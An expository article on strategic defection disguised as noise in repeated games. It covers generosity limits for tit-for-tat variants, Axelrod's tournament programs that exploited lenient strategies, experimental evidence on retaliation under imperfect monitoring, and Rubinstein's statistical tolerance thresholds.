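# Strategic Defection Disguised as Noise in Repeated Games

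## Repeated games in which a mistake and a betrayal look alike

Strategic defection disguised as noise is a way of exploiting a forgiving partner. It can arise wherever two parties deal with each other repeatedly, each has a reason to take without giving, and things sometimes go wrong by accident. A parcel gets lost, or somebody falls ill on the day they promised to help. Partners who want the arrangement to last must overlook some of these failures, so one of them can fail on purpose and let the other blame bad luck. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide, can be used to work out when this benefits the defector.

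### The donation game

Game theorists usually study the temptation to betray a partner through the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting benefits the player who does it at the partner's expense. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate.

The plainest version is the donation game, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* presents as the most basic model of reciprocity. To cooperate is to pay a cost c so that the partner receives a larger benefit b. To defect is to pay nothing and give nothing. Let b = 3 and c = 1, values that stay fixed from here on, and call the players Ann and Ben. One round then pays as follows, with Ann's payoff first:

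| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Ann gains 1 by defecting, whether Ben cooperates (she gets 3 instead of 2) or defects (0 instead of −1). Not every prisoner's dilemma has this property, as Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber point out in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a laboratory study of the donation game with errors. Because of it, every defection raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3, so the pair is 2 worse off.

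### Why repetition helps

If Ann and Ben meet once, both defect. In theory, they also defect every time if they meet a fixed number of times and both know the number. In the last round neither has a future to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that real people mostly ignore this argument until the final few rounds, which suggests that it assumes more rationality, and more confidence in each other's rationality, than people have.

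The argument cannot start when nobody knows which round is the last. Players' choices then depend on the weight of the next round relative to this one, written δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives two reasons why δ is less than 1: people care less about later payoffs, and there is always some chance that the players never meet again. A payoff of 2 in every round is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which sums to 2/(1 − δ), or 20 when δ = 0.9.

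Whether Ann should protect that 20 depends on how Ben responds to her. Suppose he plays tit-for-tat: he cooperates in the first round and then copies Ann's previous move. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport entered this rule in two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won both. A single defection against it gains Ann 1 now. Ben defects in the next round, and if she goes back to cooperating she gets −1 instead of 2, a loss of 3 that counts for 3δ today. Defecting therefore leaves her worse off whenever δ exceeds 1/3 (in general, c/b). At δ = 0.9 she gains 1 and loses 2.7. Defecting for ever is worse, since it earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. So for a patient Ann, steady cooperation is a best response to tit-for-tat, meaning that no other strategy earns her more against it.

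Repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Two players who always defect are also best-responding to each other, however long the game lasts.

### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

All of this assumes that players make the moves they intend and see their partners' moves correctly. Axelrod listed problems in carrying out a choice and uncertainty about what the other player did among the things his basic model leaves out. Researchers call the version that includes these the noisy iterated prisoner's dilemma. Noise is any chance event that turns a cooperative move into a defection or makes it look like one, or the reverse.

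Let both players use tit-for-tat, and let Ann's hand slip once, in round 3.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | cooperates (copies Ben) | defects (copies Ann) | −1 | 3 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 3 | −1 |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | −1 | 3 |

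Neither player wants this feud, but neither strategy has a way to end it. Each player averages a payoff of 1 per round instead of 2. As Geritz (2011) notes in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, the pair stays in the cycle until another mistake happens. If that mistake turns a defection into a cooperation, both players go back to cooperating. If it turns a cooperation into a defection, both defect in that round and, by copying each other, in every round that follows.

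When mistakes are equally likely in both directions, any error rate above zero leads to the same poor long-run result. One mistake turns mutual cooperation into the alternating feud. A mistake during the feud leads to mutual cooperation or mutual defection with equal chance, and a mistake during mutual defection restarts the feud. Over time the pair spends a quarter of its rounds cooperating, half feuding and a quarter in mutual defection, for an average payoff of 1 each. A lower error rate only delays this result. With a 1% chance of a mistake per player per round, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average.

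The slips themselves reduce payoffs only slightly, and nearly all the loss comes from the retaliation. Two players who always mean to cooperate, and who each slip 5% of the time, still average a payoff of 1.9 per round.

Tournament evidence points the same way, though less starkly, because tit-for-tat plays many strategies besides its own copy. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original 1980s code running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Without noise, tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays. When they gave each move a 1% chance of flipping, the average cooperation rate fell from 0.75 to 0.65 and the ranking changed considerably. Tit-for-tat fell below Otto Borufsen's entry, which ranked only tenth and behaves much like tit-for-tat but has a routine for breaking out of alternating defections.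 Knight and colleagues note that the comparison is a little unfair, since the entrants wrote for a game without errors and many would have built in more forgiveness if they had known there would be errors.

### Kinds of error, and who sees what

An honest move can go wrong in two ways. In an execution error, a player intends one move but makes the other, as when a flatmate means to cook on Tuesday but gets flu and doesn't. In a perception error, the player makes the intended move but the partner sees the other one, as when a colleague sends a promised file and a spam filter blocks it.

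To the person on the receiving end these look the same, and for many purposes one number covers both. This is the accident rate, e: the chance that the partner sees an honest cooperative move as a defection. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, which models giving under the eyes of third parties, assigns the two errors separate probabilities. If execution fails 3% of the time and perception 2% of the time, an honest move looks like a defection when exactly one of the two goes wrong, so e = 0.03 × 0.98 + 0.97 × 0.02, or just under 5%. (Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, use the term "noise level" for the probability of such accidents.)

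The difference also matters when someone tries to repair the damage. A player who makes an execution error knows it. The flatmate with flu can apologise, or accept a round of retaliation without hitting back, as in a variant called contrite tit-for-tat. After a perception error, the mover believes she cooperated, so she sees no reason to apologise and retaliation seems unprovoked.

A second distinction is between public and private monitoring. Game theorists call monitoring imperfect when players see only noisy signals of each other's moves. It is public if everyone sees the same signal. For example, two flatmates who share a kitchen both see a dirty pan, whatever the reason for it, and each knows that the other has seen it. Monitoring is private if each player receives a separate signal, as when two neighbours water each other's plants during the holidays and each sees only their own plants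 on returning. Wilted leaves may mean neglect or a heatwave, and the neighbour responsible for the watering may never learn that the plants wilted. Under private monitoring, players can disagree about what has happened between them, so they may not even agree on who started a feud.

### Forgiveness and the problem it creates

The natural remedy is to leave some defections unpunished. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Generous tit-for-tat answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection with some fixed probability g. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains that this randomness is meant to ease a dilemma between generosity and exploitability, and that it does so only while g stays below a certain limit.

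People seem to use this remedy without being told to. In an experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, 384 participants played donation games that had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. In the main treatments, the computer flipped each intended move with probability 1/8. It told players when it had flipped their own move, but showed them only their partner's actual move. Where the payoffs could support cooperation, participants kept cooperating 63–77% of the time right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. Fudenberg and colleagues call this leniency and use "forgiving" for players who punish and then give cooperation another chance. Forgiveness also became somewhat more common under noise, at 18–33% compared with 6–28%. Where cooperation was sustainable, the strategies that earned well were lenient.

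But the participants who let a defection pass did not know whether it was accidental or deliberate. A rule that responds only to what a partner appears to have done forgives deliberate defections along with accidental ones, because they look the same. If Ben plays tit-for-two-tats, Ann can defect in every odd round and cooperate in every even one. He never sees two defections in a row, so he never retaliates. She earns 3 and 2 alternately, an average of 2.5, while he averages 0.5. Under strict tit-for-tat, Ben would retaliate after each of those defections, but he would also retaliate after an honest partner's accidents.

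The problem is familiar in law. *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (Rubinstein, 1979) describes a driver who displays a parking permit with yesterday's date and says it was a mistake, and a taxpayer who leaves income off his return and swears he forgot it. The authorities can establish the act but not the intention. Punishing everyone would penalize people who really did forget, but if the authorities excuse everyone who claims to have forgotten, they should expect many people to offend deliberately and make the same claim.

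### Disguised defection

A disguised defection is a deliberate defection that the player expects the partner to mistake for noise. In an honest error, by contrast, the player meant to cooperate. An open defection is deliberate too, but does not depend on being mistaken for an accident. Examples are always defecting and tit-for-tat's retaliation, which works better if the partner understands that it is deliberate. A disguised defector needs the partner to keep cooperating, and so needs plausible deniability, which is possible only in games with noise. A player has plausible deniability when the evidence fits an accident well enough that the partner cannot justify treating the act as deliberate.

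Defectors can also try to hide a defection altogether. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* allows for observers who mistake a defection for cooperation, because defectors have good reason to misrepresent what they did. A partner who is fooled in this way sees nothing to forgive, whereas a partner facing a defection disguised as noise sees the defection and is deceived only about its source. The defector can claim to have meant to cooperate if execution can fail, or to have cooperated without the partner noticing if perception can fail.

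The definition can apply to players without minds, even though it uses the words "deliberate" and "expectation". Axelrod insisted that his framework doesn't require conscious choice and applied it to bacteria. A computer program's defection is deliberate if the program's rule, rather than chance, produces it. It is disguised if the program gains because its partner's strategy treats such moves as accidents.

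Whether disguised defection benefits the defector depends on three things. The first is the forgiving rule, which determines which defections go unanswered, such as a random share of them or every one that stands alone. The second is the amount of noise. If e is 5%, an honest Ann will appear to defect about five times in 100 rounds, and Ben must tolerate roughly that many defections to avoid feuds. If she adds five deliberate defections and he lets them all pass, she gains about 5 points and he loses about 15. The third is how much of the past Ben remembers. Tit-for-two-tats uses only the last two rounds, so it tolerates a partner who defects half the time. A player who kept count would notice that accidents at a rate of 5% almost never produce such a record. Noise does appear to push people towards longer memories. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that 65% of their participants used strategies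 that look back further than one round when there were errors, against 28% when there were none. A long memory can also help an honest partner, since Rubinstein proved that a suitable rule applied to the whole record can be lenient towards accidents and still leave nothing to gain from deliberate defection.

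## How much forgiveness a strategy can afford, move by move

Generous tit-for-tat has one adjustable number, g, the probability that it forgives a defection. If g is above a threshold that is easy to calculate exactly, a partner earns more by defecting than by cooperating.

### The limit on generosity

Suppose Ben plays generous tit-for-tat and Ann is choosing her move in the current round. Ben misreads her move with probability e, whether she cooperates or defects.

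If Ann cooperates, Ben sees it correctly with probability 1 − e and cooperates in the next round. With probability e he sees a defection, which he forgives with probability g, so his chance of cooperating is (1 − e) + eg. If she defects, he mistakes it for cooperation with probability e and sees it correctly with probability 1 − e, so his chance of cooperating is e + (1 − e)g. The difference between these chances, (1 − g)(1 − 2e), is how much a single defection lowers Ben's chance of cooperating. Here 1 − g is the share of observed defections that he punishes, and 1 − 2e measures how closely his observations track her behaviour. It equals 1 if he never errs and 0 if e = 0.5, when his observations are no better than chance.

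The penalty lasts one round. Ben reacts only to Ann's latest move, so what he does two rounds from now depends on what she does next, and she is free to cooperate then. A defection therefore saves her c now and costs her b(1 − g)(1 − 2e) in the next round, which she weights by δ. It does not pay as long as

c ≤ δb(1 − g)(1 − 2e),

which rearranges to

g ≤ 1 − c/(δb(1 − 2e)).

The limit on forgiveness is the same if the errors are slips in execution. Ann sometimes cooperates when she means to defect, and Ben sometimes cooperates when he means to retaliate, so Ann's gain from defecting and her loss from Ben's retaliation shrink by the same factor.

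With b = 3, c = 1, no noise and δ = 1, the limit on g, the probability that Ben forgives a defection, is 0.67, so he can forgive two defections out of three. With δ = 0.9, the limit falls to 0.54 at an accident rate of 10% and to 0.38 at 20%. Suppose the accident rate is 10% and Ben sets g at 0.7, above the limit. If Ann defects, his chance of cooperating in the next round falls from 0.97 to 0.73. She loses 0.24 × 3 × 0.9, or about 0.65, but saves 1 by defecting, so each defection gains her about 0.35.

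Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage that noise does to tit-for-tat, without exposing the player to exploitation. With no noise and δ = 1, the limit above on generosity becomes 1 − c/b, which matches the formula that game theorists usually credit to Molander and to Nowak and Sigmund (1992).

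Their formula limits g to the smaller of two numbers in any prisoner's dilemma. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. A single defection gains T − R now and loses R − S in the next round with probability 1 − g, so it gains nothing overall if g is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). Defecting forever earns an average of gT + (1 − g)P instead of R, so it gains nothing overall if g is at most (R − P)/(T − P). In the donation game both numbers equal 1 − c/b. In Axelrod's tournaments, where T, R, P and S were 5, 3, 1 and 0, they are 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is 1/3. Knight and colleagues added generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3, along with other newer strategies, to Axelrod's second tournament, without noise. Generous tit-for-tat came third, one place above tit-for-tat.

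Nowak and Sigmund simulated a population that began with 100 strategies in equal numbers, and let the ones that scored well spread. Strategies close to constant defection spread first. A near-copy of tit-for-tat then displaced them, and a generous version of it took over only much later. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner’s Dilemma*, cites this result as evidence that tit-for-tat does not ultimately win when random errors occur.

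### Noise lowers the limit when honest players need more generosity

At an accident rate of 20%, Ben's observations are weaker evidence of what Ann did, so he has to punish a larger share of the defections he sees to keep the same expected penalty on a real one. But more of those defections are now accidents, so he should punish a smaller share to protect an honest partner.

The conflict appears when two honest players both use generous tit-for-tat with the same g. In the long run, each fails to cooperate in a fraction (1 − g)e / (1 − (1 − g)(1 − 2e)) of rounds. When g = 0, which is strict tit-for-tat, this fraction is one half at any accident rate above zero. The table compares the generosity such a pair needs to cooperate 95% of the time with the most that either player can safely use, for b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.

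| Accident rate | Generosity needed for 95% cooperation | Generosity limit | Cooperation at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.26 | 0.61 | 99% |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 97% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 93% |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.38 | 80% |

At low accident rates, Ben can forgive enough to limit feuds with honest partners without giving dishonest ones a reason to defect. Somewhere between 5% and 10%, he can no longer do both and must choose between them. Above about 31%, the limit on forgiveness drops below zero, so even strict tit-for-tat, which forgives nothing, fails to make cooperation worthwhile for Ann.

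The limit is higher when the benefit is larger relative to the cost or the partner is more patient. With b = 10 instead of 3, Ben could set g as high as 0.81 at an accident rate of 20%, slightly more than he needs.

### Why a partner without memory need not be deceived

Ann's calculation doesn't depend on the round number or her earlier moves. If defecting against Ben once raises her payoff, so does defecting again, and her best response is to defect every round. With g = 0.7 and an accident rate of 10%, as before, Ann averages 1.91 per round over a long game if she always cooperates, 1.94 if she defects every tenth round, 2.05 if she defects every other round and 2.19 if she always defects. Ben's average falls from 2.03 when she always cooperates to −0.73 when she always defects.

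A player who defects rarely enough for her defections to look like accidents therefore gives up most of the gain. Ben forgives the fiftieth defection in a row with the same probability as the first, so Ann gains nothing by disguising hers. Disguise becomes worthwhile only against a rule that keeps some record, such as one that counts defections and punishes when there are too many.

In games where the gain from defecting depends on what the partner does, pacing defections can raise a player's average payoff even against a partner without memory. With Axelrod's payoffs, no noise and g = 0.4, Ann averages 3 by always cooperating, 2.6 by always defecting and 3.1 by alternating. Defecting gains her 2 points when Ben cooperates but only 1 when he retaliates, so she does better to defect when he is sure to cooperate. Ben never becomes more suspicious of her, so the benefit comes from this timing.

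Ann's best response also changes abruptly at the limit, from always cooperating just below it to never cooperating just above it. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* describes an experiment in which 41 West German adolescents played three games of 100 rounds against a computer. The computer used one of two probabilistic versions of tit-for-tat, each with a different best response. Participants' cooperation rates differed between the two versions as rational play would predict, whether or not they had received a hint about the computer's strategy. But the hint made them more cooperative, even where cooperating lowered their scores. People evidently notice leniency to some degree but don't fully exploit it.

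### Tit-for-two-tats and the programs written to exploit leniency

Tit-for-two-tats looks back one round further, which makes it profitable to space out defections in the donation game too. Without noise, a partner who always defects benefits from its cooperation for two rounds and then earns nothing, while one who alternates between cooperating and defecting keeps earning an average of 2.5 per round.

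Noise disrupts the alternation slightly, because Ben occasionally misreads one of Ann's cooperative moves and sees two or three defections in a row. At an accident rate of 10%, he retaliates in 9% of rounds. Ann still averages 2.23 per round, compared with 1.97 if she always cooperated. In general, alternating gains her c/2 − be(1 − 2e) per round, which is positive at every accident rate e when b = 3 and c = 1.

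Tit-for-two-tats is attractive because it treats honest partners well. At a 10% accident rate, two players who both use it cooperate in about 99% of rounds, compared with 92% for two players who use generous tit-for-tat with g = 0.5. But Ann profits from defecting against tit-for-two-tats, whereas each defection against generous tit-for-tat loses her 0.08. Tit-for-two-tats forgives predictably, so she knows in advance which defections will go unpunished. Against generous tit-for-tat, she risks punishment each time.

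Axelrod's tournaments show how quickly people spot such an opening. Before the first one, Axelrod sent prospective entrants a sample program, tit-for-two-tats, which would have won if anyone had submitted it. He said so in his report on the first tournament, which every entrant to the second received. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith then entered tit-for-two-tats in the second, where it came 24th out of 63. Other entrants had concluded from the same report that if many programs were going to be forgiving, taking advantage of them might earn more points.

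David Gladstein's TESTER defects on the first move to see whether the other program retaliates. If it ever does, TESTER cooperates as an apology and plays tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. If not, TESTER cooperates twice and then defects on every other move. Against tit-for-two-tats, TESTER's payoffs then alternate between 5 and 3, an average of 4 per move, while tit-for-two-tats gets 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. Mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3 per move.

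TRANQUILIZER, by Craig Feathers, waits longer before defecting. It cooperates for the first one or two dozen moves if the other program does too, then defects once. If the other program keeps cooperating, TRANQUILIZER defects more often. But as long as it averages at least 2.25 points per move, it never defects twice in a row or in more than a quarter of moves. When it defects in exactly a quarter of moves, a partner that forgives every defection earns 2.25 points per move and TRANQUILIZER earns 3.5.

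These were not quite disguised defections, because the tournament had no noise and a defection could not have been an accident. The exploited strategies were lenient because leniency prevented the long runs of mutual retaliation that had ruined scores in the first tournament. TRANQUILIZER still has most of the features a disguised defector would need. It builds a good record first, never clusters its defections, and limits how often it defects.

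JOSS, an entry in the first tournament, came closer still to imitating noise. It played tit-for-tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after the other program had cooperated. A tit-for-tat player that defected by mistake in a tenth of those rounds would produce the same moves, so in a noisy game nobody could tell the two apart from their play. But the trick only works on a forgiving partner. In a 200-move game against tit-for-tat, JOSS defected at random on move 6, after which the two programs took turns defecting. It defected at random again on move 25, and from then on both defected until the end. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236, whereas full cooperation would have earned each of them 600.

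A longer record did not always help the exploited programs either. Three entries in the second tournament, all variants of a program by Leslie Downing, estimated how the other side responded to their moves and then chose whatever seemed to earn most. TESTER cooperated just over half the time after they cooperated, so they kept cooperating. A single retaliation would have triggered TESTER's apology, but they never retaliated against it and so had no record of that response.

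TRANQUILIZER and TESTER exploited lenient programs but finished only 27th and 46th, because many of the other programs punished them. Against more than two-thirds of its opponents, each scored no higher than tit-for-tat did. They mainly affected how the other programs ranked. Axelrod found that he could predict a program's overall score very accurately from its scores against just five entries, including TESTER and TRANQUILIZER. When Knight and colleagues replayed the tournament, those five scores still explained about 96% of the variation in overall scores. In their estimates, one more point per move against TRANQUILIZER went with a 0.11 higher overall average, holding the other four scores constant. A few probing programs can be enough to make leniency a disadvantage, even if they gain very little from probing.

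### Cooperating well and resisting exploitation

These cases involve particular rules, and one might hope that a cleverer rule would escape the problem. Bendor (1993), in *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, addressed this by studying strategies in general, where earlier work had analysed specific ones. He found that imperfect monitoring creates a trade-off between cooperativeness and unexploitability. Within generous tit-for-tat, the trade-off looks like this at an accident rate of 10%, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9:

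| Generosity (g) | Cooperation between two honest players | Ben's loss per round to a constant defector | Ann's net gain from each defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 | −1.16 |
| 0.25 | 81% | 0.33 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| 0.7 | 96% | 0.73 | 0.35 |

The last two columns measure different things, both called exploitability. The generosity limit applies only to the final column. It protects Ben from a partner who works out what is in their interest and acts on it, which is presumably what Molander meant when he called generosity safe. A partner who defects regardless, out of spite or because of a badly written program, still takes 0.55 per round from Ben when g = 0.5. Any increase in generosity raises that loss, even when g is below the limit.

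Which column matters more depends on who else is playing, so noisy tournaments have had different results. In a 1991 tournament that Bendor, Kramer and Stout reported in *When in Doubt*, generous strategies did well and tit-for-tat did rather poorly. Less generous strategies had the advantage when Knight and colleagues added noise to Axelrod's second tournament, whose programs were not written for noise. The winner cooperated in 61% of moves, less than the field's average, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70%. A slightly greedy strategy can do well when many of its opponents are easy to exploit.

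### How much people retaliate when they cannot see clearly

According to the formula for the generosity limit, players who want to deter defection should retaliate more when their information is worse. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, tested whether people do this in an experiment with 224 students in Tokyo. Each student played five repeated games with a 29/30 chance of continuing after every round. Cooperating lowered a player's own score by 10 points and raised the partner's by 55.

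Monitoring was private, and each player received only a good or bad signal of the partner's move. The signal was correct 90% of the time for half the participants and 70% of the time for the other half, which correspond to accident rates of 10% and 30%.

Kayaba and colleagues measured retaliation as the gap between how often people cooperated after a good signal and how often they did after a bad one. For someone who always cooperates after a good signal, this gap is 1 − g. Many participants sometimes defected even after good signals, but the calculation still holds with the gap in place of 1 − g. Deterrence requires a gap of at least c/(δb(1 − 2e)), where δ is the chance of continuing. This minimum is 0.235 with the accurate signal and 0.47 with the poor one.

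They also proved the stronger result that two players who both use generous tit-for-tat are best-responding to each other only if the gap is exactly this large. Under this strategy, each player cooperates in some rounds and defects in others, so both moves must earn the same. If Ben retaliated more than necessary, Ann would do best to cooperate whatever she saw, so she would have no reason to retaliate herself.

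| | Signal correct 90% of the time | Signal correct 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Overall cooperation | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Observed gap | 0.365 | 0.289 |
| Gap needed for deterrence | 0.235 | 0.47 |
| Net gain from each defection, in points | −5.5 | 3.9 |

The required gap doubles when the signal gets worse, but the observed gap shrank slightly. The last row applies the section's formula to these gaps to show how much a partner would have gained or lost by defecting. With the accurate signal, she would have lost 5.5 points per defection, because participants retaliated more than they needed to. With the poor signal, she would have kept about 4 of the 10 points she saved by defecting. Averaging over participants rather than decisions gives smaller gaps, 0.297 and 0.247, but the same pattern.

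Kayaba and colleagues checked whether people were punishing in ways this measure misses, such as defecting for several rounds after one bad signal, by estimating what share of participants used each strategy on a long list. Strategies with lasting punishments made up only about 13% of the group with the poor signal. Versions of generous tit-for-tat accounted for more than half of each group. Counting players who ignored the signals, 64% of the poor-signal group retaliated too weakly to deter defection, and 9% retaliated more than necessary. People also didn't make up for bad information with longer memories. Strategies that wait for several bad signals made up 21% of the group with the poor signal and 37.5% of the group with the accurate one, although the 21% figure is imprecise.

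One possible explanation is that people punish according to how likely their partner is to have defected, rather than how much punishment would deter defection. Based on overall cooperation rates, about 62% of bad signals followed a real defection in the accurate-signal group and about 61% in the poor-signal group, where there were more false alarms but also more defections to detect. Participants who considered only whether their partner had probably defected would therefore have had almost the same reason to retaliate after a bad signal in both groups. Good signals were less reassuring in the poor-signal group, where about 22% followed a defection, compared with 2% in the accurate-signal group. On this reasoning, the gap should shrink as the signal gets worse, as it did. The experiment did not measure participants' beliefs, so this remains a guess. Kayaba and colleagues suggest only that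 people have motives for retaliating beyond maximising their payoff.

Whatever the motive, people were easier to exploit when their signals were less accurate. Their typical response depended on a single signal, so a partner in the poor-signal group could have defected every time, with no need to ration her defections or make them look like accidents. But Kayaba and colleagues estimate that only 4.5% of that group always defected, while 88% used broadly cooperative strategies.

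## Tolerance thresholds on a long record

Ann needs no disguise against a partner who reacts only to her last move. If Ben instead counts her defections and retaliates only when there are more than chance would plausibly explain, he can let most accidents pass, and Ann has to keep her deliberate defections rare enough to hide among them. Her gain depends on Ben's tolerance threshold (the highest rate of observed defections he lets pass) and on how far it exceeds the accident rate.

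### Rubinstein's model

Rubinstein studied this problem as a game between society and one of its members. The person can commit an act that benefits them and harms everyone else, such as leaving income off a tax return. If they refrain, the act still happens by accident with probability e. Society sees the act but not the intention behind it, and chooses between acquittal and a fixed penalty. The person's payoffs are as follows:

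| | No act | Accidental act | Deliberate act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society acquits | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Society punishes | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Only the order of these numbers matters. An unpunished accident is worth as much as a deliberate offence. Rasmusen (2005) remarks in his notes on the paper that this makes sense for underpaid tax.

If the game is played once, society has two bad options. If it acquits everyone, people offend, because offending brings 4, which is more than they can expect from refraining. If it punishes every act, people refrain, because offending brings 2 and refraining brings 2.9 on average at e = 5%, but society then punishes honest people for their accidents.

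Repetition gives society a record to use. In Rubinstein's rule, it punishes an act in round t + 1 only if the share of the previous t rounds in which the act occurred is greater than

e + √(2k·e(1 − e)·ln ln t / t),

where k is any number above 1 and ln ln t is the natural logarithm of the natural logarithm of t. The part after the plus sign is the margin, which shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

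The law of large numbers guarantees that an honest person's share of accidents approaches e, but the share can still cross a threshold that is also approaching e. If the margin shrinks too fast, these crossings never stop. The law of the iterated logarithm gives the exact limit on how fast the margin can shrink. An honest person's record crosses the threshold infinitely often if k is below 1, but only finitely often if k is above 1, in which case society eventually stops punishing that person for good. The theorem doesn't limit how many punishments come before then.

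Deliberate offending gains nothing in the long run. An act adds at most 1 to the basic payoff of 3, so if somebody's average payoff is above 3 + e plus the margin, acts must have occurred in more than the tolerated share of rounds. Society is then ready to punish, so the next payoff is at most 3, and the average falls until the record is back within the threshold. Since the margin shrinks to zero, nobody can keep their average above the 3 + e that an honest person earns.

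Rubinstein adds that a fixed margin ε would break this result. A person could deliberately offend forever in any share of rounds below ε, and society would punish them only finitely often. With a share of ε/2, for example, their record would settle near e + ε/2, which is below the threshold of e + ε. With no margin, society would punish even an honest person infinitely often.

The number of deliberate offences can grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Rasmusen's summary of the proof, that a person will find it worthwhile to offend deliberately only a finite number of times, is therefore slightly too strong.

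### How much room the margin leaves

Ben can apply the same kind of rule to Ann. While her record is within the threshold, he cooperates whatever she does. When it is over the threshold, he answers each observed defection with one of his own, which reduces her payoff by 3δ, more than the 1 she gains by defecting.

Over n rounds an honest Ann has ne accidents on average, with a standard deviation of √(ne(1 − e)). If Ben sets his threshold three standard deviations above the average, Ann's room is the number of defections between the average and the threshold. The table shows her room for e = 5% under this threshold and under a fixed margin of two percentage points.

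| Rounds | Expected accidents | Room at three standard deviations | Largest hidden gain per round | Room at a fixed two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 6.5 | 0.065 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 21 | 0.021 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 65 | 0.0065 | 200 |

Stretches with many accidents partly offset stretches with few, so the total's typical deviation from its average grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. A record 100 times as long gives Ann ten times the room for disguised defections, but her gain per round falls to a tenth. Rubinstein's margin with k = 2 leaves her almost the same room (5.4, 19 and 65).

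The fixed margin is too strict for short records and too loose for long ones. After 100 rounds it would wrongly flag 13% of honest partners, compared with about 0.4% for the three-standard-deviation threshold. The two rules allow the same margin at about 1,070 rounds. Beyond that, the fixed margin allows for accidents that almost never happen, and a dishonest Ann can keep taking two points in every 100 rounds.

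Ann can use all of her room below the threshold only if she knows how Ben has read her moves. Under public monitoring, she can watch the count and stop when it nears the threshold. Under private monitoring, she has to leave a reserve for accidents she cannot see. If she limits her deliberate defections to one standard deviation, she can make about 2, 7 and 22 of them over the three record lengths, with a 2–3% chance of exceeding the threshold.

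A tolerance threshold encourages deliberate offending below it, even where nobody offends by accident. *Optimal Penalties for Repeat Offenders* (Endres and Rundshagen, 2016) models offenders who do not know how long they will live and an authority that wants to achieve a given level of crime at the lowest cost of punishment. The optimal scheme imposes no penalty up to a certain number of convictions and the maximum penalty beyond it, with at most one intermediate step. People with short records then offend more than they would under a uniform penalty, but the authority saves on punishment because it seldom has to impose the penalties it threatens for longer records.

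### Impatience and short relationships

Rubinstein's players care only about their long-run average payoff, so their payoffs in the first million rounds don't matter to them. If Ann discounts the future, however, she cares most about the early rounds, when her room to defect is largest relative to the length of the record.

Suppose she defects as soon as the three-standard-deviation threshold allows another defection, and accidents occur at exactly their average rate. Her deliberate defections then fall in rounds 3, 10, 22, 38, 59 and so on. At δ = 0.9, they are worth as much to her as an extra 0.13 in every round. This falls to 0.053 at δ = 0.99 and 0.018 at δ = 0.999. The gain shrinks as she becomes more patient, but each tenfold reduction in 1 − δ still leaves somewhat more than a third of it.

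A cleverer rule could not do much better in this respect. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, proved that in games with finitely many moves and noisy signals, the payoff players lose compared with full cooperation shrinks no faster than roughly the square root of 1 − δ, whatever strategies they use. Players can lose this payoff by tolerating defections or by punishing honest players, but they cannot avoid both.

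Discounting also weakens the threat of punishment. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, points out that reliable statistical evidence takes time to build up, and that a punishment far in the future deters an impatient person less. He adds that Rubinstein's strategies do not seem to carry over to players who discount. Suppose Ben responds to detection by defecting forever. If Ann can defect undetected for τ rounds, she gets 3 in each of them and nothing afterwards, so cooperation is better for her only if δ^τ is at least 1/3. That requires a δ of at least 0.33 for τ = 1, 0.947 for τ = 20 and 0.9945 for τ = 200.

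Short relationships cause similar trouble even when nobody discounts. Over 20 rounds, an honest Ann has one accident on average, and an allowance of three standard deviations adds 2.9 defections, so she could defect deliberately in almost 15% of rounds. If she knows which round is the last, nothing deters her from defecting in it. Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, proved a weaker result for relationships of known length: if the relationship is long enough, the parties can reach a cooperative arrangement in which neither could gain more than a small amount by breaking it. The smaller that amount, the more rounds the theorem requires.

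### Windows, fresh starts and new names
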